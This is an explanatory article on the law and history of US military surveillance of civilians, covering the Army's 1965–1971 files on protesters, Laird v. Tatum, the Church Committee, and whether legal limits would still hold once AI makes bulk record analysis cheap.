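# Military surveillance of civilians in the United States, and whether its legal controls would hold with AI

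## Which rules separate the military from civilian life in the United States?

Military surveillance of civilians occurs when a country's armed forces gather and use information about people outside those forces. In the United States, the best-known episode ran from 1965 to 1971, when the Army kept files on about 100,000 civilians, most of whom had done nothing unlawful. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, read Americans' telegrams for decades. Much of this was domestic intelligence, which is information that officials gather inside the country to warn or inform themselves rather than to prosecute anyone. It is called population monitoring when it covers a large part of the population and most of those people are not under suspicion. Such monitoring used to require many clerks. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now read and connect records in bulk, so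 it matters more than before whether the law forbids the practice or whether the labor it required had limited it.

Americans' distrust of soldiers in civilian affairs is older than the country. British troops policed Boston before the Revolution, the Declaration of Independence listed standing armies among the king's offenses, and the Third Amendment bars the government from housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. But the Constitution does not forbid using troops at home. According to the Congressional Research Service's legal survey *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), the courts do not appear ever to have accepted a general constitutional ban on military involvement in civilian life. The separation between military and civilian life rests mostly on ordinary statutes and, below them, on the Defense Department's own regulations.

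### Which bodies count as military

Army intelligence studies enemy forces, and its counterintelligence agents guard the Army against spies. The NSA, founded in 1952, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The Defense Intelligence Agency, founded in 1961, assembles intelligence on foreign militaries for the secretary of defense and for commanders. Both agencies are part of the Defense Department, but civilians do much of their work, and neither deploys soldiers on the streets. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), from a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, covers the NSA and "the military" in separate chapters. The law makes a similar division, and statutes written with soldiers in mind fit the NSA badly. The NSA's main limits are the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance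 Act of 1978 (FISA), with its secret court, and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order for intelligence work outside that act.

Members of the National Guard ordinarily serve their state under the governor, and courts have held that the Posse Comitatus Act, the main statute against military policing, does not apply to them in that role. It also does not apply when the federal government pays them but the governor commands them. Once a president calls them into federal service, they are part of the Army or the Air Force and the Act applies, so they may be barred from police work they could do under the governor.

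### The Posse Comitatus Act

A posse comitatus was the group of ordinary people a sheriff could summon to help keep order. In 1854 the US attorney general declared that soldiers could be summoned like anyone else, which let federal marshals call on troops to help return people who had escaped slavery. After the Civil War the Army stayed in the South, and by 1877 some Republican state governments there apparently depended on it to survive. Democrats, who controlled the House of Representatives, responded by adding a clause to an Army spending bill, and the clause became law in 1878.

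The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to willfully use the Army "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. Congress later extended the Act to the Air Force and, in 2021, to the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force.

Whether the military has violated the Posse Comitatus Act depends on what it means to "execute the laws." In 1973 the Army helped federal officers besiege Native American activists at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, and the prosecutions that followed produced the tests that courts still use. The military violates the Act if the police make direct active use of its investigators, if its involvement pervades police activities, or if it regulates, forbids or compels what citizens do. An Army agent could sit at the back of a public meeting, note who speaks, and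 send the list to headquarters without being used by the police, arresting anyone or giving any orders. It is hard to say which law that agent would have executed.

Courts also allow the armed forces to act for a military purpose, even if the police benefit. This rule is easy to apply on a base, but decisions about actions off base conflict. Some judges require only a logical link to the military, while others require a specific one. In *posse comitatus*, a series of posts on the site Techdirt, Cushing and Masnick describe how the Trump administration has relied on this rule by declaring large areas reaching the Mexican border to be "national defense areas," where troops may arrest people as trespassers on military land.

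Separate rules cover surveillance on behalf of the police. A 1981 law requires the secretary of defense to keep military personnel out of searches, seizures and arrests. The department's regulations go further and bar personnel who assist the police from carrying out surveillance of individuals or serving as undercover agents. This is the closest that the law on military policing comes to banning surveillance, and it has gaps. The 2013 version of the regulations excludes certain intelligence activities. The 1981 law also encourages the armed forces to give the police information they pick up in their own operations, although the committee report suggested that Congress did not mean to permit anything like the Army's files of the 1960s. In 1991 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded that military personnel could scan private property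 from the air with infrared sensors. It reasoned that the "search" Congress had forbidden them meant at most one involving physical contact with people or their property. If that is right, it is hard to see how reading a database could count as a search.

The closest a court has come to judging military monitoring of a whole population was in a child pornography case. A Navy investigator searched for illegal files on computers across Washington State, whether or not their owners had any tie to the military. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reasoned that allowing this would make the Act's restrictions meaningless, and threw out the evidence. A larger panel of the same court agreed that the Navy had broken the rules but allowed the evidence, because the government was already correcting the practice. The court ruled on the search only because a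 defendant on trial could challenge how the government had found him, and most people in a monitored population never become defendants.

The Congressional Research Service found no officially reported prosecution under the Act, and signs of only two, both soon after 1878. The Act works mainly because officers obey it, sometimes too cautiously. According to a 1981 House of Representatives report, it was ambiguous enough that some commanders refused to give help that was legal.

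### Sending troops into a disturbance

The largest exception to the Act is the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes dating back to 1792 and now found in sections 251 to 255 of Title 10 of the US Code. Section 251 lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. Section 252 requires no request and applies when obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Section 253, which Congress wrote to combat the Ku Klux Klan, covers violence that deprives people of rights their state fails to protect. President Eisenhower relied on sections 252 and 253 to get nine Black students into a Little Rock high school in 1957. The president must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein 2022) calls the law vague and rarely used, and describes the power it grants as broad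 but not unlimited.

In 1967 Michigan's governor asked for troops to help stop rioting in Detroit, and President Johnson sent them. In April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., Johnson sent troops to Washington, Chicago and Baltimore. The Army used these deployments to justify gathering information on civilians. In the 1972 case Laird v. Tatum, Chief Justice Warren Burger summarized the reasoning that soldiers sent to unfamiliar cities need information even more than the local police do, and that with it they can restore order with a minimum of force.

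The statutes grant no power to collect that information in advance. *Civilian Demonstrations Near the Military Installation* (Peterson, 1992), by an Army lawyer, summarizes a Senate subcommittee's analysis, which concluded that no such power could be implied. The president may send troops only after deciding that civilian forces are inadequate, and until then civilian agencies can gather whatever information is needed. *Laird v. Tatum and Article III Standing in Surveillance Cases* (Vagle, 2016) also finds no provision for watching citizens before a president has committed troops. The Army's argument has some merit, since an order to calm an unfamiliar city by the next day implies some preparation. But it justifies collecting street maps and police contacts much better than it justifies keeping notes on who spoke at a rally. The Supreme Court left the dispute open because it held that the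 plaintiffs had shown no injury of their own.

Officials did not always rely on the statutes. Before the 1967 antiwar march on the Pentagon, they considered using what is now section 252 but rejected it because violence was only predicted. They relied instead on an implied right to protect government property. Meanwhile, the Army authorized agents to infiltrate the groups that planned to march.

A recent lawsuit tested the limits on deployment itself. Section 12406 of Title 10 lets a president take the Guard into federal service in case of invasion, rebellion, or inability to execute the laws with regular forces. President Trump used it in June 2025, during protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles, and sent 4,000 Guard soldiers and 700 Marines (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*). The resulting lawsuit raised separate questions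 about whether the president could take over the Guard and what the troops could do once there (JURIST, *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*, 2025). Judge Charles Breyer (2025) at first found no proof that the troops' conduct had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. After a three-day trial, he ruled in September 2025 that it had, but the Ninth Circuit paused that order. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the takeover of the Guard was likely illegal. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, stresses that the judges treated such decisions as open to review and gave the president only limited deference. The deployment had ended months earlier, after a Supreme Court ruling in a related Illinois case.

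California was able to sue the day after the first troops deployed because the deployment was visible, but the public does not see an analyst open a file. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes replacing the present laws with a single statute that has enforceable limits and judicial review. Congress could use such a statute to settle whether the Army may collect information on civilians before any order to deploy.

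### Surveillance before 1965

The Army had watched civilians long before Detroit. Peterson places the first extensive effort in the First World War, when officers looked for German spy rings that never materialized, then turned to German immigrants and later to opponents of the war. The work shrank in peacetime and grew again with each crisis, including the Bonus March of 1932, when veterans converged on Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus. *A mythical vision of a non-meddling military* (Bussey, 1992) discusses Roy Talbert's history of the years 1917 to 1941, which found that military intelligence paid more attention to leftists and reformers at home than to foreign spies. It watched the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and Eleanor Roosevelt. Ralph Van Deman, the founding figure of military intelligence, kept a private collection after he retired, and in 1937 he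 offered the FBI 85,000 index cards on people and groups he considered subversive. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, declined, partly because the cards were the wrong size to merge with the bureau's own. Agreements in 1941 and 1942 reserved domestic surveillance to the FBI, but the Army continued it, and by the early 1960s was collecting information on civil rights activists. Peterson is probably right that this happened because the First World War had left a structure and a plan behind, counterintelligence agents at home had too little to do, and their civilian superiors often did not know what the agents were doing.

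### What the Constitution protects, and at which stage

Two constitutional amendments apply most directly to military surveillance of civilians. The First Amendment protects speech, religion, the press, peaceful assembly and petition, and courts have read it to protect association as well. Surveillance can harm these freedoms without forbidding anything, through a chilling effect in which people give up lawful speech or association because they fear being watched. The Fourth Amendment protects people, their homes and their papers against unreasonable searches and seizures, and often requires officials to get a warrant from a judge. It binds soldiers as well as police, but only when they search or seize something. Attending an open meeting is neither a search nor a seizure, and under the third-party doctrine people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a company.

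Surveillance has four stages. For example, a nurse parks outside a public library one evening to attend a meeting about rents. An Army agent across the street writes down the license plates, which is collection. The list goes into a database and stays there for ten years, which is retention. In the sixth year an analyst types in the nurse's plate to see what comes up, which is a query. The analyst sends the result to a police department, which is dissemination. Analysis can happen at any time after collection. Software might link the plate to a vehicle registration, a charity's donor list and sightings in other parking lots on five other evenings, and infer that the nurse is an organizer, which no single record shows.

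Most of the rules apply when information is collected. The Fourth Amendment applies if an agent searches something, the Posse Comitatus Act if the agent is helping to enforce the law, and FISA chiefly if someone intercepts a communication. Intelligence agencies also follow minimization procedures, which limit how long they keep information about U.S. persons (citizens, lawful permanent residents and U.S. organizations) and who may see it. Some programs also restrict queries of stored data. Few rules govern analysis. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts, with exceptions, the records that agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but no general rule stops an agency that lawfully holds two records from combining them.

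The Army's system of the 1960s passed through the same stages. According to Burger, agents attended public meetings, clipped newspapers and reported to headquarters at Fort Holabird, Maryland. Their reports were then sent to Army posts and stored in a computer. The appeals court in the case had said that, on the evidence so far, the information was "nothing more than a good newspaper reporter would be able to gather." That may have been true of each item, but the law had no term for what changes when a thousand reporters' notes are put in one searchable index.

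The main events from the start of the Army's program to the most recent court ruling are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | The Army begins the file-keeping on civilians that lasts until 1971 |
| 1967 | Troops go to Detroit; the Army expands its collection on protest |
| January 1970 | Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposes the program in *The Washington Monthly* |
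| March 1971 | The Defense Department issues its first formal limits on information about civilians |
| June 1972 | The Supreme Court turns away the Army's targets in Laird v. Tatum, by five votes to four |
| January 1975 | The Senate creates the Church Committee |
| 1978 | Congress passes FISA |
| 1981 | President Reagan signs Executive Order 12333; Congress lets the military share information and equipment with the police |
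| 2008 | Congress adds Section 702 to FISA, allowing warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad |
| 2013 | The Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Section 702 in Clapper v. Amnesty International; Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, discloses the agency's programs |
| June 2025 | President Trump sends the Guard and Marines to Los Angeles |
| September 2025 | A federal judge rules that the Los Angeles deployment violated the Posse Comitatus Act |
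| October 2026 | The Ninth Circuit rules that the federal takeover of California's Guard was likely illegal |

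## What did the Army do between 1965 and 1971?

The Army's surveillance program grew out of school desegregation. In 1962 troops went to the University of Mississippi after rioters tried to keep out its first Black student, and officers afterward wanted to know more about the towns where they might have to go next. The following spring, Major General Creighton Abrams proposed a permanent "civil rights intelligence center" to study the people active in the movement, "both black and white," according to *Spies Among Us*, a history of the program in The American Scholar. The Pentagon did not formally adopt the proposal, but within five years the Army had built a larger operation.

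On January 1, 1965, the Army put its counterintelligence groups around the country under a single Army Intelligence Command, with headquarters at Fort Holabird. The command's agents, about 1,200 of them in some 300 offices, mainly checked the backgrounds of people who needed access to military secrets. The command also had to warn the Army of civil disturbances. The Army's riot plan, code-named Steep Hill, called for agents to start gathering information when it became clear that troops might go to a particular city, but it did not forbid them from starting earlier or limit what they could collect. That summer 34 people died in a riot in Los Angeles. Army officials later argued that it had seemed only prudent to watch more or less continuously.

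*Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), by the staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, is the fullest account of the Army's files on civilians. It analyzes the printouts and publications that survived, and treats 1965 more as a reorganization of the surveillance than as its beginning.

### How riot planning became political monitoring

The riots in Newark and Detroit in the summer of 1967 led the Army to expand its surveillance. Major General William Yarborough, then the Army's intelligence chief, told subordinates to collect a picture and a biography for every name that came up in reports. He predicted that the people behind the riots would turn out to know each other and to have trained "in Havana or Peking or some damned place." Senate staff later found no evidence that anyone had organized the riots. In a report from early 1968, Army intelligence conceded that there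 was no hard evidence of a communist conspiracy, but considered the threat of one serious enough to require "constant observation."

In December 1967 an Army panel recommended continuous investigation of radical groups. The Army then assigned particular units to the cities it considered most unstable. The units' commanders put on civilian clothes, toured their assigned cities with police contacts, and compiled notebooks on local gun shops, liquor stores, militants and business leaders. The Intelligence Command, which had mostly relied on information from the FBI, the police and the press, began routinely sending out its own agents, often undercover.

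The assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968 set off riots in 120 cities. The Army responded by creating the Directorate for Civil Disturbance Planning and Operations, a staff of 180 that prepared to send 10,000 troops to each of 25 cities at once. By July 1969 the directorate had a $2.7 million war room under the Pentagon. On May 2, 1968, the Army also issued an information collection plan, under which agents were to report on each city's unemployment, its Black population, its militant groups and any "wide-spread sense of injustice" among its residents. Robert Froehlke, the assistant secretary of defense who later explained the program to Congress, conceded that the plan covered almost anything about people or organizations active in a community where a riot was possible.

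Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee, did not think the officers had meant any harm. In a preface to the staff's study, he wrote that officers trained in counterinsurgency abroad wrongly saw demonstrators as an opposing force rather than as citizens who might have a legitimate grievance, so they collected what they would have collected on an enemy. He blamed civilian officials for the program's growth. In the middle of a crisis, Pentagon officials had issued vague orders that let intelligence officers gather whatever they considered necessary, and neither those officials nor Congress had any routine way to review the results. Each level of command then expanded the orders it received, and secrecy kept superiors from seeing what the levels below them were doing.

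The documents support most of Ervin's account, but vague orders may have mattered less than he thought. The Strike Command, a joint Army and Air Force headquarters in Florida, was running a computer file on civilians by April 9, 1968, two months before the deputy secretary of defense signed the first of the vague directives. At Fort Hood, Texas, a corps headquarters built its own computer file without the Army's intelligence staff knowing. Counterintelligence agents attached to combat divisions had little else to do, and commanders judged collection by speed and volume. Civilian officials also disagreed about the program. Early in 1969 David McGiffert, the departing under secretary of the Army, restricted covert operations, partly because he and his colleagues feared embarrassment. The Nixon administration's appointees disagreed with him, and by that summer the program was no longer under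 threat.

### The route of one report

The Army kept a record of a meeting against the draft at the First Unitarian Church in Philadelphia on March 15, 1968. It noted that a chapter of Women's Strike for Peace had organized the meeting, that about 200 people came, and that there were no incidents. It also recorded who spoke and what was said. Conrad Lynn, who wrote about resisting the draft, replaced the chaplain William Sloane Coffin as main speaker, and a representative of a group that advised conscientious objectors said that many local lawyers were taking draft cases.

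The surviving summary does not identify who reported the meeting, but the Senate staff worked out the route such reports took. An agent in plain clothes, or a contact in the police or the FBI, passed the news to the nearest military intelligence office. A duty agent there wrote it up as a spot report, a form with six or fourteen numbered paragraphs for who, what, when and where. The report then went up the chain of command by teletype, and every office along the way kept a copy. Brigadier General William Blakefield, who ran the Intelligence Command, often urged his agents to "beat the A.P.," meaning the Associated Press.

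The reports all arrived in one room at Fort Holabird, next to a warehouse collection of about eight million security clearance, criminal and counterintelligence dossiers. Analysts sorted them, sent some to other agencies, and summarized the important ones for clerks to copy onto punch cards. The paper reports were filed in cabinets by date. The weekly summary sent out on March 19 included the Philadelphia meeting. It went to the Pentagon, the five armies based in the United States, several combat divisions and a headquarters in Hawaii, among others, and later became the basis of Laird v. Tatum.

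A report in the computer was much easier to find than one in a cabinet. Each entry had numeric codes for the type of event, the organizations, the source and the place, and a grade for how reliable the information was. People of interest had nine-digit numbers, so an analyst could look up a person's number and get everything agents had reported about them. The staff read printouts on five well-known activists, which included one person's airline, flight number and hotel, and the number of people at a church meeting. The same coding let the Intelligence Command list an organization's members, or organizations with overlapping memberships.

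Few people who received the reports seem to have wanted them. *Ervin Hearings on Privacy, III* (Ervin, 1971), in the Congressional Record, includes a statement by Edward Sohier, who worked in the Counterintelligence Analysis Branch. The branch wrote studies for the Army's leaders and received as many as 100 spot reports a day by teletype. Sohier gave as a typical example a report that 200 people had met in a Philadelphia church without incident. Analysts read almost all these reports, decided they were worthless and threw them away, but that didn't remove the copies in the offices the reports had already passed through.

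### What was in the data banks

By 1969 the Intelligence Command was receiving about 1,200 spot reports a month. Its computer was one of several, because almost every major Army command in the country kept its own files. The largest files the Senate staff examined or found in inventories are below. The staff often had only part of a file, so some of the counts are minimums.

| Data bank | Keeper | Contents |
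|---|---|---|
| "Mug books" | Intelligence Command, Fort Holabird | Photographs and details of just under 1,000 people, in five of six volumes |
| Compendium | Counterintelligence Analysis Branch | Two volumes on cities, more than 100 organizations and 345 people |
| Microfilm archive | Counterintelligence Analysis Branch | About 117,500 documents, half or more on civilian politics |
| Biographic file | Intelligence Command's computer | About 4,000 people |
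| Incident file | Continental Army Command's computer, Fort Monroe, Virginia | 4,398 reports from January 1969 through February 1970 |
| Personality file | Continental Army Command's computer, Fort Monroe | Nearly 5,500 people, in five of six volumes |
| Organization roster | Fort Hood's computer | 247 organizations and 337 people |
| Card file | Fourth Army, Fort Sam Houston, Texas | 100 feet of index cards, or 100,000 to 120,000 cards |

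The mug books gave each person's photograph, home address, occupation and any arrests. Some of the photographs came from police files and others apparently from street surveillance or school yearbooks. According to Christopher Pyle, the former officer who exposed the program, one of the editors described the set as a blacklist of people who might cause trouble for the Army. The Compendium was prepared more carefully and distributed more widely. The Army authorized about 350 copies for the FBI, the CIA, NASA and many other recipients, including defense attachés abroad, one of them in the Soviet Union.

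About 30 percent of the reports in Fort Monroe's incident file came from the Intelligence Command, 27 percent from city police, 21 percent from the FBI and 5 percent from the news media. The staff found the names of President Nixon and many members of Congress in the file, usually because someone had demonstrated where they spoke. Ervin's name was there because 20 people had picketed one of his speeches.

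The size of a command's files had little to do with the danger of riots in its area. The Fourth Army, which covered the Southwest, one of the quietest parts of the country, probably had the largest card file in the Army. The commands also paid little attention to each other. When the staff looked for 100 well-known names from the Fort Monroe computer in the biographic file at Fort Holabird, they found only 22. Army officials had assured the Senate that the Pentagon's intelligence staff closely supervised this work, but that is hard to believe when the data banks differed so much.

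Nobody knows how many civilians the Army had files on. The usual figure of 100,000 is the Senate staff's guess at a minimum, after allowing for duplicates and files on the dead. The Harvard Crimson's *the surveillance scene everyone must know* (1970), drawing on Pyle's articles, put the number in the millions. That is much too high if it covers only the political files the staff described, but it may also include the eight million dossiers kept next door to them. Defense officials said the program took less than 5 percent of the Intelligence Command's effort, but in Washington, D.C., the command had more than 20 agents on it full-time, over 15 percent of the local force.

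### How analysts labeled people

The Army used codes to describe people in its biographic file at Fort Holabird so that a computer could sort them. The code book listed 257 occupations, including chicken farmer, and 770 organizations, including the League of Women Voters, the National Council of Churches and the God's Children Motorcycle Gang. For a person's ideology, analysts could choose among 13 labels, such as "leftist," "pro-Castro," "pro-U.S." and "violent action inclined." Another column showed whether the Army had derogatory information on the person, but not what it was.

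At Fort Hood, analysts sorted organizations into 12 categories. They put the NAACP under "civic action" and King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, under "poverty agitation." They put the American GI Forum, a Mexican American veterans' group, and the League of United Latin American Citizens under "Latin-American militants." They also coded the size of many groups, a practice the Senate staff thought they might have copied from estimating an enemy's strength.

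Analysts at Fort Monroe graded people on their "character," which usually meant whether they were militant, and on their "effectiveness" as leaders. One woman was graded "above average" for effectiveness. Her entry described only letters to officials and newspapers about the futility of civil defense. Another person was in the file for asking the Army how it trained police in riot control. A soldier's entry connected him with Soka Gakkai, a Japanese Buddhist movement, because his wife had accidentally registered the family as members while getting a souvenir scroll in Japan. When the Senate asked how analysts had chosen the grades, the Defense Department replied that no records of this existed.

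For the same reason, nobody can say how often the labels were wrong. No one measured it at the time, and most entries did not include enough to check. But what evidence there is suggests that errors were common:

- Ralph Stein, a former analyst in the Counterintelligence Analysis Branch, testified that the branch's codes divided people into communists and non-communists. When analysts could not tell, they had to choose arbitrarily, and as a result many people who were not communists went into the files as communists.
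- The editors of the Compendium described the NAACP as legitimate and legal. In two of its collection plans, the Army listed the same group as one that tried to "create, prolong, or aggravate racial tensions."
- One entry in the mug books accused a civil rights leader of being a "sex pervert." The staff found that this was demonstrably false.
- In the biographic file, only 943 of the 3,398 entries the staff read gave any reason for listing the person. The most common reason was a subscription to *The Bond*, an underground newspaper critical of the military.

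A subtler problem was that analysts could imply a claim without making it. In the Compendium's entry on the Black United Front, a coalition of moderate and militant groups in Washington, they noted that communists had often used the term "united front." They said they could draw no conclusions, but added that joining such a front gave "indications of possible communist dominance or influence." A commander reading quickly would probably remember the suggestion of communist influence.

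Arrest records were also misleading, because analysts seldom recorded how a case ended. In one volume of the mug books, 94 of the 237 entries were for young Black people about whom the Army knew nothing except a single arrest in Alabama, either for parading without a permit or for violating what was apparently a town ordinance. Including them in the book made the arrests look more important than they were. Copies of spot reports also went into the dossiers of people being considered for security clearances. The staff could not say how many clearances the Army had unjustly denied as a result.

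### Undercover agents, private lives and radio

Agents collected much of their information openly, but some worked undercover. Before the antiwar march on the Pentagon in October 1967, some dressed as hippies and joined the planning meetings in New York. About 45 rode to Washington on the protesters' buses and slipped away to report from pay phones, and another 125 mixed with the crowd. They carried specially coded draft cards so that police could quickly release them if they were arrested, but a military policeman clubbed one of them. In 1968 agents infiltrated the Poor People's Campaign, a protest that King had planned before his death, and spent about 26,000 hours watching its camp in Washington. At the Democratic convention in Chicago that summer, a team calling itself Midwest Video Associates filmed interviews with protest leaders. Agents in North Dakota investigated reports that a college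 fraternity planned to tear up its town, and found that it was planning a keg party.

John O'Brien, a sergeant in Evanston, Illinois, recruited and ran such agents in 1969 and sometimes went undercover himself. His statement is among those Ervin published. The Evanston office needed Fort Holabird's approval before each undercover operation. It had nine cabinets of files on about 800 organizations and people. One file was on Adlai Stevenson III, then the state treasurer and later a US senator, who, according to The American Scholar, had attracted attention by supporting the activist Jesse Jackson.

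The Army also recorded personal details unrelated to politics. The Compendium listed one activist's unpaid bills and canceled credit card, the combined monthly salary of another and his wife ($775), and psychiatric diagnoses. It also listed two men's draft deferments, granted for reasons that included flat feet and sexual maladjustment. Agents could not have learned these details by watching rallies, and much of the information seems to have come from military medical files, draft boards and credit companies, which had collected it for their own purposes.

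The Army Security Agency, which normally intercepted foreign military signals, also monitored private radio transmissions inside the United States from 1967 to 1970, according to the Church Committee. Before the march on the Pentagon, the Army ordered the agency to be ready to jam the protesters' radios. The agency's charter prohibited such jamming, which would have interfered with the march instead of only monitoring it.

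### Was any of it useful?

Army officials had reasons for keeping these records. The Sixth Army, which covered the West Coast, argued in its inventory of files that troops in a strange city use less force if they know whom they face, a point Burger later summarized. Fourth Army headquarters, defending the Fort Hood computer, added that commanders who received the information only when they deployed could not absorb it in time. J. Fred Buzhardt, the Defense Department's general counsel, said the Fort Monroe computer was meant to help predict disturbances in which federal troops might have to intervene.

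Some of what the Army collected fits these arguments. The Compendium's editors estimated how much force it would take to end a major riot in each city, and found 22 cities and urban areas that would probably need federal troops. A commander could use these estimates, but the editors based them largely on census, crime and employment figures, and a one-page summary for each city was enough. The Army also kept files on people, and the Senate staff could not see how knowing anyone's religion, income or marital status would help an officer stop a riot.

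The Army also did poorly at predicting riots. Analysts at Fort Monroe counted the incidents in each period and called the change from the previous period a "trend." They had no theory of how the number of church meetings or picket lines in the country was related to the chance of a riot in a particular city, and the staff described the result as "data rich and theory poor." One commander, who heard on tape that Coretta Scott King had mentioned her husband's dream, asked his subordinates to find out what the dream was. After Newark, Detroit and the march on the Pentagon, the Army concluded that everything its agents had learned was available from the press.

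Ervin and Pyle judged the files most harshly, but Ervin had opposed the program from the start and Pyle was a consultant to his staff. The Army's own general counsel also called the files "the most worthless damn things I had ever seen," and Sohier and Stein, who had worked with them, were nearly as critical. I have found no account by a commander who used the files in a riot and was glad to have them.

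The files were no use in a riot, but they could still do harm. They held home addresses, political opinions, psychiatric histories and rumors about people's sex lives, and the staff pointed out that someone could use this information for blackmail. The staff found no sign that the commanders at Fort Monroe intended to, but nothing in the system would have stopped a successor who did. The files did so little in large part because the Army had too few people to read them and make the connections. That protection would weaken if reading the files took less labor.

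### Exposure, denial and destruction

Pyle was an Army captain who taught intelligence. On a visit to Fort Holabird in early 1968, he saw a stack of punch cards about civilians. The card for Arlo Tatum, who ran a group that advised conscientious objectors, recorded only that he had once given a speech at the University of Oklahoma on objectors' legal rights. Pyle left the Army that July and wrote an article. According to Common Dreams (2020), The New York Times turned it down. The Washington Monthly published it in January 1970, and 41 newspapers carried it.

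At Fort Holabird, superiors told an analyst to remove everything Pyle had mentioned from the files. At the Pentagon, the Army's intelligence staff formed a group of about eight people to answer questions from Congress and the press. Sohier, its only enlisted member, recalled that the group began by denying every charge, true or not, and at one point gave false information to the Army's own general counsel. When people asked about computers, the group said there were none without checking what the Army's computers were doing.

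Robert Jordan, the Army's general counsel at the time, tried to find out for himself what files the Army kept. On January 16, General Blakefield told him that the mug books and the biographic file did not exist. On February 9, Jordan went to Fort Holabird with the under secretary of the Army, and the colonel in charge of the program again denied that the biographic file existed. The surviving copy of that file is dated the same day. Jordan did not learn the truth until February 17, when a courier brought the wrong printouts to the Pentagon. Within two days, the Army ordered the destruction of the mug books and the Fort Holabird computer files.

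The *Chicago Sun-Times* disclosed two others, the Compendium on February 26 and the Fort Monroe computer the next day. The secretary of the Army ordered a search for more, which turned up the Fort Hood roster that April. Officials still did not mention the computer in the Pentagon's war room, which stayed secret until *The New York Times* wrote about it in July 1971. Its operators had been tracking expected protests, and one list from October 1969 covered 177.

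The Army was slow to get rid of the files. By late August 1970 it had certificates of destruction for fewer than half of the mug books. The Counterintelligence Analysis Branch microfilmed the Compendium before destroying its office copy, and Sohier knew of another office that had photocopied it. In July officials discovered that someone could still rebuild the Fort Holabird incident file, and another tape turned up later. In Minneapolis a lieutenant who believed in the program hid files on people at the bottom of a security container, and advised other offices to put theirs inside files on organizations, which the rules still allowed. He destroyed his own files, about 50 pounds of paper, after a television documentary about his unit.

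The destruction also got rid of evidence. No full copy of the incident file at Fort Holabird survives, although the Justice Department had promised to keep one for Laird v. Tatum. Soldiers worked around the clock for two weeks to cut documents about civilians out of the Counterintelligence Analysis Branch's microfilm, and the Senate never received a report on what they had removed.

Pyle published a second article in July 1970, and Ervin hired him as a consultant. O'Brien had left the Army that June but kept visiting the office in Evanston, where former colleagues told him they were still collecting information on civilians and running undercover operations. In December he wrote to Ervin, who read the letter to the Senate. The reports of files on elected officials embarrassed the Army into its most serious effort yet to shut the program down, and Ervin opened hearings in February 1971. The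 Defense Department issued its first formal restrictions in March. By 1972 Ervin thought the systematic monitoring had stopped for the moment, though he had no doubt that officers had hidden many records.

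## What did the Church Committee find?

Ervin's hearings exposed the Army's files, but the Army had also asked the NSA for help, a request that stayed secret until 1975. On October 20, 1967, the day before the march on the Pentagon, General Yarborough asked the NSA's director for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organizations. The NSA was already receiving copies of most international telegrams that left the country and keeping lists of names to search for.

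In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists at home, although its charter gave it no role in internal security. President Nixon had resigned over Watergate that August, and few senators still trusted agencies to describe their own activities truthfully. In January 1975 the Senate created an 11-member select committee, known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. John Tower, a Texas Republican, was vice chairman. In the resolution creating the committee, the Senate asked whether existing laws adequately protected citizens' rights and whether the NSA, which President Truman had founded by a secret directive, needed a law of its own.

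The committee could subpoena witnesses and read classified records, but it depended on the agencies to tell it what existed. When its staff asked the NSA in June 1975 about copied telegrams, the NSA confirmed nothing. In July it offered to brief only Church and Tower. It gave the staff a detailed briefing in September, after newspapers had printed parts of the story. The executive branch refused to supply witnesses for a public session, so Church read an account of the program into the record on November 6. The following March, as the staff's final report was about to go to press, the Defense Department disclosed that a lower-level NSA employee had another file on the program. The new papers put the program's start in August 1945 instead of 1947, but the committee's main volume on domestic surveillance still gives 1947.

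### Seven findings

The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) covers the FBI, the CIA, the NSA, the Army and the Internal Revenue Service, and has seven major findings.

The Church Committee found that officials broke the law, often without asking whether they were doing so. Between 1940 and 1973 the CIA and the FBI ran 12 programs to open mail, which is a crime. In the longest one, in New York, the CIA screened more than 28 million letters over 20 years and opened 214,820, about three-quarters of them chosen at random. CIA officers told each other in writing that the program had no legal basis. In 1962 they agreed to deny everything if the press found out and, if that failed, to find a scapegoat. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission told Army officers that the Army's radio monitoring was illegal and that the attorney general had disapproved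 it, but they continued for another two years. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence work for a decade, testified that he had never heard a colleague ask whether a course of action was legal. When officials recognized a legal problem, they frequently tightened the program's secrecy instead of ending it.

The agencies also watched far too many people, and the committee attributed much of this to undefined terms. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had limited federal investigations to conduct "forbidden by the laws of the United States." In the 1930s President Roosevelt told the FBI to investigate "subversive activities," and no president through Kennedy defined the term in his orders. Unlike a criminal investigation, a search for subversion had no clear point at which to stop. The FBI began investigating the NAACP in 1941, after 15 Black mess attendants protested discrimination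 in the Navy, and reported within a year that the group tended to avoid communists. It kept watching the group for 25 years. As late as 1966, agents phoned a chapter, pretending they wanted to join, to learn how many members it had.

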